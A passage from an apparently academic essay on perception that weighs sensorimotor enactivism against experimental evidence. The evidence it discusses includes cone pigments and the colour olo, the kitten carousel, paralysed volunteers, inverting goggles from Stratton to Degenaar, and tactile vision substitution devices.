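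They also asked the men to mix red and green light until the mixture matched a yellow light. The men with serine tended to need less red. A rough calculation shows why, using a standard formula for the way visual pigments absorb light. Choose units of green light (545 nm) and red light (670 nm) so that one unit of each, mixed together, matches one unit of yellow light (589 nm) for a man with alanine. The cones then respond as follows, on an arbitrary scale. (S cones hardly respond to any of these lights.)

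| | Green | Red | Green and red mixed | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M cones, both men | 30.4 | 4.4 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| L cones, man with alanine | 32.0 | 38.6 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| L cones, man with serine | 31.4 | 56.0 | 87.4 | 76.9 |

The mixture and the yellow light produce the same responses in the man with alanine, so he cannot tell them apart. In the man with serine, the mixture excites the L cones about 14 per cent more than the yellow light does, so it looks too red to him. To get a match, he has to cut the red light by about a fifth and raise the green by about 3 per cent. The correction would be smaller under the smaller estimate of the difference between the pigments.

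A difference of one amino acid can change experience, at least in the sense that two men looking at the same pair of patches disagree about whether they match. The man with alanine cannot learn to tell the patches apart, because once two lights have produced the same responses in his cones, nothing later in the visual system can separate them. In this respect, the case resembles the one in which only one of two people could see that two posts were at different distances.

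A ripe tomato may still look the same to the two men. Each has had his own cones all his life, and his brain may have adjusted to them, much as it may adjust to the distance between his eyes. A colour match shows whether two things look the same to a person, but not how they look to that person.

### Adding a pigment, and exciting one kind of cone alone

People with different pigments might differ in other ways, so the best evidence comes from experiments that change what the cones do and leave the rest of the body alone. Mancuso and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, treated two adult male squirrel monkeys that had been dichromats since birth. Before the treatment, the researchers trained the monkeys for more than a year to find a patch of coloured dots among grey ones and touch it for a reward. The monkeys could find most colours but failed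 with a blue-green and a reddish violet, which dichromats of their kind confuse with grey.

The researchers then injected a harmless virus carrying the gene for the human L pigment beneath each monkey's retina, and some of the M cones began to make that pigment. About 20 weeks later, the monkeys started to find the colours they had missed, and they could still do so more than two years afterwards. The improvement came around when the new pigment reached high levels, so the monkeys do not seem to have needed a long period of learning after that. Mancuso and colleagues suggested that the new signals used circuits the monkeys already had for telling blue from yellow.

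It is harder to say what the monkeys now see. Thompson (1992), in *Novel Colours*, distinguishes differences in sensitivity, where one person sees more shades between red and yellow than another, from differences in the number of dimensions of colour vision. He illustrates the second with the philosopher Frank Jackson's fictional character Fred, who easily sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same colour to everyone else. Thompson argues that if Fred sees an entirely new hue, his whole colour space must have a different structure from ours. It must also connect with ours by a chain of resemblances, or we would have no reason to call the new quality a colour.

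By this standard, the monkeys gained a dimension of colour vision. A dichromat always confuses some hues with grey, and after treatment the monkeys no longer did so in the test. But the test measured only which colours they could tell apart, so it doesn't show whether they now see new hues or see familiar blues and yellows where they used to see grey.

The colour called olo is a useful second case because human participants can describe what they see. Normally, nobody's M cones respond alone, because any light that excites them also excites L cones, S cones or both. Fong and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, avoided this by aiming light at single cells. They mapped about a thousand cones in a small patch of the retina and classified each by type. An infrared system then filmed the retina 60 times a second to track the eye's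 constant small movements, while a computer identified the cones in view and a laser delivered a tiny dose of light to each chosen cone.

Five people with normal colour vision took part. *Hello, olo* (2025), in the optometry magazine OT, reports that they described the result as a "blue-green of unprecedented saturation". This description alone would be rather weak evidence, because at least one of the five, Austin Roorda, belonged to the research team (*A New Color Comes into View*, Optics & Photonics News). Colour matching gives better evidence. The participants had to add white light to olo before any light of a single wavelength would match it, so olo was more saturated than the purest ordinary light of a similar hue. When the researchers deliberately made the laser miss its targets slightly, the participants saw the laser's ordinary green.

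The people who saw olo could place it between blue and green, so it is not a new hue in Thompson's sense. It lies in the familiar three-dimensional colour space, but outside the range that ordinary light can produce. Still, it shows that a change in the pattern of cone responses, with no change in the rest of the body, can produce an experience that nobody gets from looking at ordinary objects.

### Receptors or movements

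Someone who rejects enactivism can accept all of these results. They show that colour experience depends on the cones, whereas sensorimotor enactivists hold that seeing a colour is a skilful activity. Olo is awkward for these enactivists because the participants saw a more saturated colour without ever having had a chance to practise with M cones responding alone. An enactivist could answer that the participants were applying old skills to new input, but then the difference in what they saw seems to come from the input and not from the skills.

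The sensorimotor theory offers an account of how eye movements could affect colour experience. The centre of the retina has a different mix of cones from the edges, and a yellow pigment at the centre filters the light. Cone responses therefore change in one characteristic way when the eyes move away from a red patch and in another when they move away from a green one. If seeing red consists in a practical grasp of such changes, people who learn a new link between eye movements and colour should come to see colours differently.

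O'Regan and the psychologist Aline Bompas tested this prediction by revisiting a disputed experiment that Ivo Kohler published in 1951. People wore spectacles that were blue on the left and yellow on the right, so the world looked bluer when they looked left. After 40 minutes, their colour judgements varied with the direction of their eye movements, compensating for the tint. In *More evidence for sensorimotor adaptation in color perception* (2006), Bompas and O'Regan produced a similar effect without spectacles. During training, each eye movement to the left ended on a red patch on a screen, and each movement to the right ended on a green one. Afterwards, patches looked slightly greener when people had moved their eyes to the left and slightly redder when they had moved them to the right.

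Richters and Eskew (2009), in *Quantifying the effect of natural and arbitrary sensorimotor contingencies on chromatic judgments*, repeated the screen experiment with 15 people. In 400 training trials, the participants looked at a red spot on the left and a green one on the right and reported whether the two had the same shape. Before and after training, they judged which of two nearly neutral spots was redder. The point at which two spots looked equally red moved by 0.39 of the standard deviation, or scatter, of a person's own judgements. In physical terms, the shift was about twice the smallest red-green difference that a practised observer can detect.

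Even before training, people tended to judge spots on the left as redder, which Richters and Eskew traced to a very slight unevenness in the screen. The training might merely have removed that bias, so they reversed the colours for ten more people, and the shift reversed as well, to −0.40. Up-and-down eye movements with blue and yellow spots gave a shift of 0.55 in seven people. When high and low tones replaced the eye movements, the 15 people tested showed no effect. Although the researchers did not track anyone's eyes, these controls make it fairly clear that people's eye movements can influence the colours they see.

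Before training, participants judged spots bluer after an upward movement. This was unexpected, because people often see blue sky when they look up, and over a lifetime the same kind of compensation should make such spots look yellower. Richters and Eskew suggest that the sky over Boston may not be blue often enough, or that yellowish lamps overhead may cancel its effect, but they did not test either idea. They found no sign that this everyday regularity had affected colour judgements as 40 minutes of training did.

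It is also doubtful that the trained effect supports a constitutive claim. Richters and Eskew compare it to the McCollough effect, in which people who have looked at stripes of one colour and orientation later see the opposite tint on colourless stripes of the same orientation. That change in colour depends on the orientation of the stripes and requires no particular movement. The visual system may correct for the direction of an eye movement as it does for other circumstances. Movement would then have a causal influence on the experience of colour, but the experience would not consist in it.

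In his 2025 paper, Thompson defends the stronger view that colours are constituted by relations between the environment and a perceiver's sensorimotor invariants, the regularities that hold as the perceiver moves. His evidence is that different animals have incommensurable colour worlds. This is good evidence that colour depends on the perceiver, but not that it depends on movement, because the number of receptor types and the way the nervous system compares their signals seem enough to explain how many dimensions an animal's colour vision has.

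Pigeons are a better example for him. Thompson and colleagues point out that a pigeon has two regions of sharp vision in each eye. It uses one for still or slow things in front of it and the other for fast-moving things to the side, and the two regions differ in sensitivity to colour. So the colour a pigeon sees may depend on how it turns its head. But the movement may only determine which part of the retina the light reaches, and the difference in colour may come from the receptors there.

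Showing that movement is part of colour experience would require perceivers whose cones respond identically to the same light, but who have learned different things about moving their eyes and continue to see different colours. Bompas and O'Regan's method comes closest to this, and it produced a small shift after less than an hour of training. Nobody has yet shown how large the shift would become, or whether it would last, if people lived with the new regularity for months.

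## Moving and being moved: kittens, observers and paralysed people

Bompas and O'Regan changed what happened when participants moved their eyes, but all their participants were free to move. Another way to test whether movement is part of perceiving is to give two perceivers the same stimulation but let only one of them produce it by moving. In 1963 psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens, and Varela, Thompson and Rosch used the result to support enactivism in *The Embodied Mind*.

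### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein worked with ten pairs of kittens that had grown up in the dark. For three hours a day they put each pair in a lighted cylinder with striped walls, where a bar turned on a central post. One kitten was harnessed to one end of the bar and could walk around the cylinder. The other sat in a small gondola at the other end, and a mechanical linkage made the gondola copy the first kitten's movements. The two kittens saw much the same thing, but only the active kitten's walking changed what they saw. The passive kitten could move its legs, but this didn't move the gondola.

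Held and Hein then gave the kittens three tests. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws as the edge came near, and they checked whether it blinked at an approaching object. They also used an apparatus called the visual cliff, in which the kitten had to step down from a platform onto glass, with a patterned surface just beneath the glass on one side and far beneath it on the other. The active kittens stretched out their paws, blinked and always stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens did not stretch out their paws or blink, and they chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, they too stretched out their paws and avoided the deep side.

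Varela, Thompson and Rosch wrote that the passive kittens had behaved as if they were blind. They concluded that animals see objects through "the visual guidance of action" and not by extracting features. The results support a narrower claim, because the tests measured how the kittens responded to objects and not how those objects looked to them. In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2006) points out that the passive kittens walked around after their release and responded to objects, if clumsily. He thinks that both kittens in a pair may have had the same visual experiences, and that only the active one knew what those experiences meant for its body.

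Research on human infants makes Prinz's reading plausible. The psychologist Karen Adolph found that infants who have learned to avoid risky drops while crawling do not automatically avoid them when they start to walk. Presumably they still see the drop, so an infant's behaviour at an edge seems to depend partly on what it has learned about its current way of moving.

Hein and colleagues (1970) let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. Afterwards, the kittens stretched out their paws and avoided the cliff when they looked through the first eye, but failed both tests when they looked through the second. Weak legs, timidity or ignorance about edges cannot explain the failure, because the same animal did well with its other eye. The kitten lacked some connection between one eye and its movements. Prinz could say that the kitten saw the drop through that eye but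 could not use what it saw. An enactivist could say that seeing the drop consists in having the connection. A kitten cannot report how the drop looks, so the experiment does not show which view is right.

Other kittens in these studies grew up unable to see their own paws. They learned to guide their walking by sight but could not guide a paw accurately to a target. Hein later reported that kittens must be able to guide their walking by sight before they can learn to guide their reaching by sight. A kitten that finds its way around a room but misses what it reaches for must see a good deal, so failing a test of visually guided behaviour is weak evidence that an animal cannot see.

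Prinz also goes too far in saying that nobody ever replicated Held and Hein's experiment. Hein's follow-up studies found similar deficits, though other researchers had trouble replicating the result. Walk and colleagues (1988) suspected that passive kittens simply paid less attention. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one without walking, while kittens that saw as much light but had less to interest them did not. But the kittens watching the cars moved their heads a lot, so they may have learned from those movements.

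Held also found that adults wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked about, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. However, several other laboratories then found that people could adapt to such prisms even when someone else moved them. By the late 1970s, the usual view was that moving oneself helps but is not essential.

Evidence from infants is mixed. *Depth perception by the active observer* (Wexler and van Boxtel, 2005) describes an experiment with infants about seven and a half months old. The experimenters hid an object on one side of a table while the infant watched, then moved the infant to the opposite side. Infants who could crawl on hands and knees tended to search in the right place. Those who could not tended to search on the side where the object had been, relative to them, before the move, as if they hadn't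 allowed for their own change of position. But Prinz cites a study by Rivière and Lécuyer (2002) that found no deficit in the visual understanding of space in infants whose muscles had wasted. Crawling may speed up an ability that infants can also acquire in other ways.

### The same light, a different shape

Kittens and infants are still learning to use their eyes, but Wexler and van Boxtel also review experiments in which adults' own movements changed the shape they saw, even though the pattern of motion reaching the eye was the same.

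If a patch of dots grows taller without growing wider, you could be looking at a flap that leans away from you and swings up towards the vertical, or at a half-open door that comes towards you while turning edge-on. The door's approach makes its image larger in both directions, while the turning makes it narrower, so at the right approach speed the width stays constant. If the door slants at 45 degrees, is 1 m away and turns at 10 degrees a second, that speed is about 17 cm a second.

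Observers who kept still mostly saw the surface that corresponds to the flap. When they moved their heads forward and received the same pattern of motion, they saw a mixture of the flap and the door. Wexler and van Boxtel attribute this to the visual system's assuming that most things stay where they are. If you are moving forward at 17 cm a second, the door can produce the pattern by turning on the spot, whereas the flap would have to retreat from you at exactly your speed.

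When the experimenters moved people's heads for them, their answers fell between those of the active and the motionless observers. Wexler and van Boxtel infer that two kinds of signal affect the shape people see. One comes from the muscles and balance organs, which register a movement whoever causes it. The other is a copy of the brain's command to move, which exists only when people move themselves. In an earlier experiment, Wexler (2003) also had people propel a wheelchair with their hands. Although they were moving themselves, their perception differed from when they moved their heads. So the effect seems to depend on which movement a person commands.

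Animal studies show a similar difference between walking and riding. Certain cells in a rat's brain each respond when the rat faces a particular direction. Those directions shifted a lot when a cart carried the rat into a new chamber, and much less when the rat walked there.

The results on depth conflict with a common view that Susan Hurley called the Input-Output Picture. As *Action-based Theories of Perception*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains, this view holds that moving affects perception only by changing the input to the senses. In Wexler's experiments, people saw different things even though their eyes received the same input. A defender can reply that the copy of the command and the signals from the balance organs are inputs too. That seems a fair description of the results, and it would make the dependence on movement causal, as Clark said of the aeroplane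 cabin that seems to tilt.

As with the cabin, slightly different balance organs might make people see slightly different things, but the experimenters designed this display to be ambiguous. In an ordinary room, people could usually tell from shading, texture and the use of both eyes whether something is a flap or a door.

### People who cannot move

If perceiving is something people do with their bodies, a person who can do nothing should not perceive. Prinz objects that people can still see despite conditions such as spinal injuries, paralysis of the eye muscles and Lou Gehrig's disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, adds locked-in syndrome, in which people are fully conscious but can seem unconscious because they do not act.

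Many people with these conditions can still move their eyes or head, so an enactivist can say that they still explore. Aizawa remarks that Noë treated paralysis as if it meant quadriplegia, the loss of movement in the arms and legs. Drugs that block nerve signals to muscles cause a more complete paralysis without putting anyone to sleep. Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024) write in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* that these drugs are involved in almost all cases of accidental awareness under general anaesthesia, which can be traumatic even without pain.

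The most useful reports about vision come from *Visual experiences during paralysis* (Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011). Six volunteers took a muscle-blocking drug while awake, and a ventilator breathed for them. Electrodes picked up no activity in the muscles around their eyes. The investigators lifted the volunteers' eyelids, and once the drug had worn off, the volunteers described what they had seen. All six said their vision had seemed normal, though one had noticed some areas partly fading and another's vision had blurred because of displaced contact lenses. Six people's recollections are a small body of evidence, but they are enough to refute the claim that nobody can see without moving.

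The researchers also asked the volunteers to try to move their eyes. In a lighted room, they tried to look back and forth between investigators standing to the left and right. Four saw each face become as clear as if they were looking straight at it, and one saw the whole room move. In the dark, they tried to look away from a small light. Four saw it move in the direction they tried to look, and three found they could draw circles and triangles with it. The clarity of the faces was probably an illusion, since a volunteer who tried to read a sentence could make out only a few words in the middle.

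Something similar happens with the sense of one's own limbs. *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, a philosophical paper on the experience of acting, describes an experiment in which Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves and then tried to bend their fingers. They felt great effort and felt their fingers straighten slightly.

Whitham and colleagues think that the brain sends a copy of each eye-movement command to an internal model of the scene. O'Regan and Noë deny that there is such a model, but they could say that the volunteers expected a face to sharpen when they looked at it, and that this expectation affected what they saw. Neither explanation requires the eyes to move.

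The volunteer whose vision partly faded may have experienced an effect that Noë uses as evidence. People stop seeing an image that stays fixed on the retina, and Noë takes this to suggest that seeing requires movement. Prinz answers that people do see the image at first, and that the effect shows only that seeing depends causally on movement. He compares this to a lamp with a motion sensor, which shines only when something moves, although its light does not consist of movement.

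### Knowing what a movement would do

In a passage that Aizawa quotes, Noë says that neither he nor O'Regan considers action necessary for experience. O'Regan compares a motionless perceiver to someone who pauses while tying their shoelaces and is still engaged in tying them. On their view, experience depends on knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies. The paralysed volunteers had been acquiring this knowledge all their lives, and the drug did not remove it.

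This answers the objection but weakens the theory. Noë has also called perception "a kind of skillful activity on the part of the animal as a whole". A paralysed person may still have the skill, but does little with the body as a whole. Someone who believes that seeing happens in the brain could accept nearly all that remains of the theory, adding only that the brain learned to see while the body could move. Movement would then be necessary for learning to see, but not for seeing afterwards.

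Keefer (2009), in *Defending Noe's Enactive Theory of Perception*, takes Noë's claim to be that practical knowledge is one of the things that make up experience, alongside working eyes and an environment to look at. You see only the front of a tomato, for example, but Keefer explains that you experience it as round because you grasp that more of it would come into view if you walked around it. On this reading the claim is still constitutive, but knowledge, rather than movement, is part of what makes up the experience.

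Critics doubt that seeing requires so much knowledge. Noë links knowledge of an object's shape to what vision scientists call an aspect graph, a map of all the object's distinct views and how movement leads from one to the next. Briscoe (2008), in *Vision, Action, and Make-Perceive*, reports one scientist's count of 26 views for a cube and more than 100,000 for a sculpture by Giambologna. He objects that Noë has confused seeing a shape with recognising it. People can see the shape of a cloud they have never seen before, and some people with brain damage can no longer recognise objects but still see depth normally. An enactivist might answer that perceivers have a general grasp of how views change rather than a separate map for each object. Even then, the knowledge need not concern one's own movements. Prinz points out that a person who sits still can learn how an object looks from different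 sides by watching it turn.

The reply also makes it harder to argue that small changes in the body change experience, because a bodily change need not alter what a person has already learned, as the case of the pianist Martins suggested. The paralysed volunteers are a more direct example, since the drug reduced their ability to move by far more than healthy people ordinarily differ, and their vision still seemed normal until they tried to move their eyes. Lifelong differences between people may still affect experience.

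The reply also implies that a person who had never been able to move at all could not have learned to see as others do. The infants with wasted muscles are not a clear test, because such diseases usually leave eye movement intact. Some enactivists avoid the problem by broadening what counts as activity. Di Paolo includes shifts of attention, so he would count a person with locked-in syndrome who learns to control a computer through brain signals as active. By that standard, Walk's kittens were active when they watched the toy cars, and so is almost anyone who is awake. This protects enactivism from the paralysis objection, but it no longer distinguishes the walking kitten from the riding one. It also weakens the link between experience and any particular body, since creatures with very different limbs can all pay attention.

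## Goggles that turn the visual world upside down

If what people see depends on their knowledge of how movement changes stimulation, making that knowledge wrong should change what they see. Paralysing volunteers could not test this, because the drug left their knowledge intact and correct. Goggles that invert the view are a better test. They leave the eyes, limbs and brain as they were, and the wearer can move freely, but each movement now has a different effect on the light reaching the eyes.

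The eye's lens casts an upside-down image on the retina, so inverting goggles turn that image the right way up. If experience depends only on where light lands on the retina, the world should look upside down at once and stay that way until the goggles come off. On the sensorimotor account, vision should partly break down at first, because the wearer's knowledge of how movement changes stimulation no longer applies. It should return to normal as the wearer masters the new relation, even though the light still lands in the unusual place.

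### What the wearer has to learn

*Movie files of the experiment on adaptation to left-right reversing goggles*, a web page from the Japanese research institute NICT, describes a person wearing goggles that swap left and right. The person's right hand holds a computer mouse, with a coffee cup just behind it. Through the goggles, the cup seems to be behind the left hand. If the wearer reaches for it with the left hand, what looks like the right hand moves in an unexpected direction.

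The philosopher Jan Degenaar wore such goggles himself and analysed the conflict in his thesis, *Perceptual engagement*. If a lamp on your left appears on your right, you must turn your eyes right to look straight at it, as you would for anything that appears there. But if you turn your head instead, you must turn it left, because the goggles move with your head. The two movements therefore indicate different locations for the lamp.

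Turning the head while wearing the goggles also makes the room seem to move. Without goggles, a turn of 10 degrees to the right shifts the image of a lamp 10 degrees to the left relative to your head, and the visual system compensates for this. With the goggles on, the image shifts 10 degrees to the right. If the visual system still compensates for a leftward shift, the lamp should seem to have moved 20 degrees to the right. Degenaar saw something like this. The scene swept past him in the same direction as his head movement, but faster.

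### Stratton's eight days

George Stratton, a psychologist at the University of California, invented the experiment and published his results in 1896 and 1897. He covered one eye and wore lenses in front of the other that rotated everything he saw by 180 degrees, swapping left and right as well as up and down. The first trial lasted three days and the second eight. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) gives his total wearing time as 87 hours. At first, taps seemed to drip upwards and his feet seemed to walk on the ceiling.

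Stratton wrote in *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* that by the seventh day he could pace around his room and feel completely at home in it, as long as his legs were in view or nearly in view. His hands now seldom went in the wrong direction, although they often went too far or not far enough. The parts of his body that he could see had come to feel as if they were where he saw them. His scalp and shoulders, which he never saw, mostly felt as if they were in their old places. Once, as he moved a heated iron with his right hand, he felt his unseen left hand shrink from it, although that hand was several feet away.

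On the eighth day, he reported that everything was "right side up" as long as he felt his body to be in its new position. When the old feeling of his body came back, he seemed to be looking at the scene "from an inverted body". The harmony was greatest when he was active. If he sat still, the old positions tended to return, but they gave way as soon as he started rocking his chair.

People on both sides of the later dispute have cited Stratton, partly because he used "upright" in an unusual sense. He thought that a whole visual scene could be upright or inverted only in relation to touch and movement. Normally, a touch on the foot suggests a place in the visual field, and looking there confirms it. The lenses broke these associations, and over the week he formed new ones. In his sense, he saw upright when he saw things where he felt them, which could be true even if his visual field had stayed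 exactly as it was on the first day. Stratton also noticed that his visual memories from before the experiment kept their old arrangement, the opposite of the scene in front of him. Degenaar takes this as a sign that Stratton's vision remained different from normal vision.

### The Innsbruck experiments

From the early 1930s, the psychologist Theodor Erismann and his student Ivo Kohler ran much longer experiments at the University of Innsbruck. Some of their goggles distorted the view, some swapped left and right, and others used a mirror to turn the view upside down. Kohler wore a reversing pair day and night for 124 days, from November 1946 to March 1947.

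Sachse and colleagues describe three typical phases. For the first three days, the world looked upside down, and wearers held cups the wrong way up or lifted their feet to step over a ceiling lamp. By the fifth day, an object could suddenly look upright when a wearer traced its shape by hand. From the sixth day, wearers saw everything upright all the time and behaved without mistakes. Some rode bicycles and motorcycles or went on ski tours. When wearers took the goggles off, the world looked upside down again for a few minutes.

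Nobody seriously disputes that the wearers' behaviour recovered, but the claim that they came to see the world upright is less secure, because other accounts of the same experiments report more mixed results. According to a 1961 review by Heinrich Kottenhoff, the wearers of the upside-down mirrors saw a given object sometimes upright and sometimes inverted, depending on the context. He thought they were interpreting an inverted image using what they knew. Kohler also reported that letters could still look reversed after much of the scene looked normal. For part of each day, a participant of the psychologist James Taylor wore goggles that swapped left and right. On the eighth day, this man saw a chair on both sides of himself at once, and the copy on the correct side looked rather ghostly.

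Degenaar argues that reports like these make no sense if visual experience is a picture that is either inverted or not. A signpost in a picture cannot be the right way round if the words along it are reversed. He prefers to think of seeing as a collection of skills that can adapt at different rates. That would also explain why observers disagreed so much about whether things looked normal again.

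### Testing for upright vision

The Innsbruck claim was based largely on what wearers said. In 1999, David Linden and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt published an experiment that also used tasks whose results should change if upright vision returned. Four men, three of them from the research team, wore inverting goggles for six to ten days. Linden wore prisms that had the same effect as Stratton's lenses, and the others wore mirrors like those from Innsbruck.

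All four could walk without a stick by the third day. In the second half of the experiment, they found their way through a crowded department store and rode a bicycle. Their fine motor skills recovered less well, and copying a model in building bricks still took about twice as long on the last day as it had before the experiment.

One of the tests used shading. Because light usually comes from above, people tend to see a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom as a bump, and the same disc turned upside down as a hollow. The goggles should therefore make bumps look like hollows, and if upright vision returned, they should look like bumps again. Three of the men gave the inverted answers throughout. The fourth man's answers became inconsistent from the fifth day, when about three-quarters of them fitted the normal orientation.

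In a reading test, the men read printed phrases, half of them flipped to cancel the effect of the goggles. They read the flipped phrases faster to the end. This is weaker evidence than the shading test, since Kohler had already found that letters took longer than the rest of the scene to look normal. Consistent with both tests, none of the men ever said that upright vision had returned. Like Stratton, they sometimes felt that they themselves were upside down.

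The researchers also scanned the men's brains while a wedge-shaped pattern rotated in front of them, to map which part of the early visual cortex responded to each part of the visual field. If the brain had flipped its map to compensate, almost none of the measured points would have kept their preferred direction. Between 64.5 and 86 per cent kept it, and the researchers attributed the rest to variation between scans. This rules out one explanation of upright vision, but it does not count against Noë. He expects objects on the left to look as if they are on the left while still activating the brain areas that normally respond to objects on the right.

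Four men are a small sample, and ten days is much shorter than Kohler's 124. But if permanent upright vision begins on the sixth day, at least some of these men should have had it. The Frankfurt results make it doubtful that upright vision returns as reliably as the Innsbruck accounts suggest.

### Degenaar's 128 hours

Degenaar's goggles swapped left and right, and he wore them for about four hours a day on 31 days. He vomited on the first day. When he tried to move a cup away from the edge of a table, he found it almost impossible to choose the right direction, and his corrections made the error worse. After 67 hours, he started to walk outside with a white stick. The walk home from his office normally took less than half an hour. His first walk home with the goggles took about an hour, and after eight more days of practice it took less than 35 minutes.

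The most important change came after 123 hours of wear, when Degenaar could see where objects were without any conflict between his eye movements and his head movements (*Through the inverting glass*, 2014). The change was sudden, like an ambiguous drawing flipping from one figure to the other. So something in how things looked seems to have changed, not only his skill at reaching for them.

Yet he says the new experience still differed from normal vision. He thinks Stratton's and Taylor's reports can both be right, because some aspects of vision become normal while others do not. His case is limited evidence because he had worked on the sensorimotor theory before he put on the goggles, as he acknowledges, and because his record ends about five hours after the change, so the remaining difference might have faded with more practice.

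### Failing to see, or seeing differently

Noë uses what wearers experience in the first days of such experiments as evidence that perceiving requires practical knowledge. He distinguishes ordinary blindness, which comes from damage to the eyes or brain, from experiential blindness, in which a person has something like normal visual sensations but cannot connect them with movement and thought, and so cannot see. Noë thinks the goggles cause partial experiential blindness, because wearers can still see colours and tell whether the lights are on. He relies mainly on the report of K, a participant in Kohler's research, who saw trucks bend, roads arch like waves and houses topple as he moved his head.

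K's case is not ideal evidence, because his prisms distorted the view without inverting it and he still recognised the trucks and the houses. Noë also holds that goggles do not at first make things look inverted, and that inverted experience is an early stage of adaptation. But Degenaar's goggles made things on the left look as if they were on the right from the first time he wore them. This had rather little effect on his experience while he kept still, but when he moved his head, the scene swept past so fast that he could not follow it, and he felt that he lacked "a firm visual grasp" of it. He seems to have seen badly only when he moved.

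Better evidence for Noë comes from what happens when the goggles come off. K then found that the room moved as he walked, that his hand missed things he reached for, and that no two points in the room stayed still relative to each other. For several hours, Stratton found the old arrangement of his room bewildering, though he hardly felt that it was upside down. The light reaching their eyes, and the way each movement changed it, were the same as before the experiment. Only what they had learned in the meantime was different. These aftereffects are hard to explain if experience depends only on present stimulation. But the brain may have changed how it corrects for head movements, in which case the influence of learning is only causal.

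In Noë's account of full adaptation, touch and hearing first fall in line with inverted vision, so that a hand that looks as if it is on the right also feels as if it is there. With active exploration, vision then corrects itself. The psychologist Charles Harris argued in 1965 that only the first change happens, so the wearer's sense of where their limbs are adapts to what they see, but vision stays inverted. The handout *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, which defends a sensorimotor view close to Noë's, lists this as a challenge. A wearer whose sense of arm position had changed to match what they saw could reach for a cup just as well as one whose vision had corrected itself, so successful reaching doesn't show whether Harris or Noë is right.

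### A creature that never makes a mistake

In a thought experiment, Clark describes a creature that supposedly sees everything upside down but always acts successfully and is never surprised by its success. Its planning and imagination fit its movements as well as ours fit our own, so it can work out a difficult climb in advance and then carry it out. Clark thinks we cannot really imagine that the world looks upside down to this creature.

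According to Clark, an experience has the strongest constitutive link to a capacity for action when we cannot imagine the experience staying the same while the capacity differs. The case of the aeroplane cabin that seems to tilt fails this test, but the case of the upside-down creature seems to pass. Once we have listed everything the creature can do, plan and imagine, it is hard to say what else "upside down" could describe. Clark ties spatial experience to dispositions to act, not to movement itself, so on his view a paralysed person can still have it.

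A critic could reply that the creature might have the visual quality we have when we see a ceiling, but has learned to treat it as belonging to the floor. A dentist who works with a mirror becomes skilful without the reflection turning round. But the dentist can compare the reflection with the rest of the room, and Stratton could compare the scene with his memories. A creature whose memory and imagination matched its vision would have nothing to compare it with. The critic can still insist that the quality is there, and our failure to imagine such a case does not prove that it cannot exist.

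The experiments do not settle this, because no wearer has become such a creature. The Frankfurt men were still slow with building bricks after a week or more, and Stratton's visual memories kept their old orientation. Linden's finding that vision stayed inverted is therefore compatible with Clark's view.

### What adaptation can absorb

If Clark is right, his creature counts against the claim that small changes in the body change experience. Its eyes could differ from ours as much as Stratton's lenses differ from plain glass, and it would still see the world as upright, because it acts, plans and imagines as we do. So in the best case for a constitutive link between experience and action, a large difference in the optics makes no difference to the experience of up and down. Noë's account of full adaptation has the same consequence. On his account, things on the left look as if they are on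 the left again while the wearer still has the goggles on. Each turn of the head still moves the image the opposite way from normal, so the sensorimotor contingencies remain altered even though this part of the experience is back to normal.

The results also bear on whether people whose eyes are slightly closer together see the same depths as everyone else. Left-right goggles reverse binocular disparity, so a hollow produces the difference between the two eyes' views that a bump normally would. In the study *Adaptation to the Reversal of Binocular Depth Cues*, one observer wore such goggles continuously for nine days, and experience proved able to reverse the relation between disparity and perceived depth. The finding comes from only one person, but it concerns how deep things looked and not just how well the observer reached for them. If a brain can learn to reverse the conversion from disparity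 to depth in little more than a week, it can very probably learn to change it by 5 per cent over a childhood.

Milder distortions can become manageable much faster, even when they remain visible. In 1933, Erismann wore distorting prisms for three weeks. On the first day, he saw walls turn into rhombuses and the rim of a cup into an ellipse. By the end of that day's notes, he described his relation to the world as "constant and secure", even though the images still changed.

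However, adaptation cannot make up for missing information, as in the case of the two posts, and some animals fail to adapt even when all the information is available. When Wolf Singer and colleagues rotated the eyes of kittens and adult cats in their sockets, neither group learned to adjust its behaviour, and within days the cats had almost stopped using their sight.

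## Vision through the skin and added senses

Inverting goggles change the light that reaches the eyes. Sensory substitution devices make a larger change by taking information that one sense normally provides, such as the shapes of distant objects, and delivering it through another. If O'Regan and Noë are right about what distinguishes the senses, people should, with practice, have an experience rather like seeing when stimulation on their skin changes with their movements as visual stimulation does.

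### Four hundred vibrating points

The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built the best-known device for vision through the skin in San Francisco in the 1960s. Their 1969 report in *Nature*, quoted in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, covers six blind people who had trained extensively with the device. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes work with the same device more fully.

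The user sat in a dental chair and aimed a television camera by turning two wheels on its tripod. The electronics reduced the picture to a grid of 20 by 20 points, each either bright or dark. Each point controlled one of 400 vibrators, set 12 mm apart in the back of the chair, which buzzed against the user's skin when the point was bright. A white cup on a dark table would produce a cup-shaped patch of vibration that slid across the user's back as the camera turned.

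Four hundred points give a very coarse picture. If the camera takes in a table one metre wide, each point covers 5 cm, so a cup 8 cm across is less than two points wide. Zooming in until the picture is 20 cm wide makes the cup eight points wide but leaves out most of the table, so the user has to sweep the camera across the table to find out what is on it. A later version, the Tongue Display Unit, delivers the pattern to the tongue. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, estimate that learning to use this unit reasonably well takes about eight hours of training.

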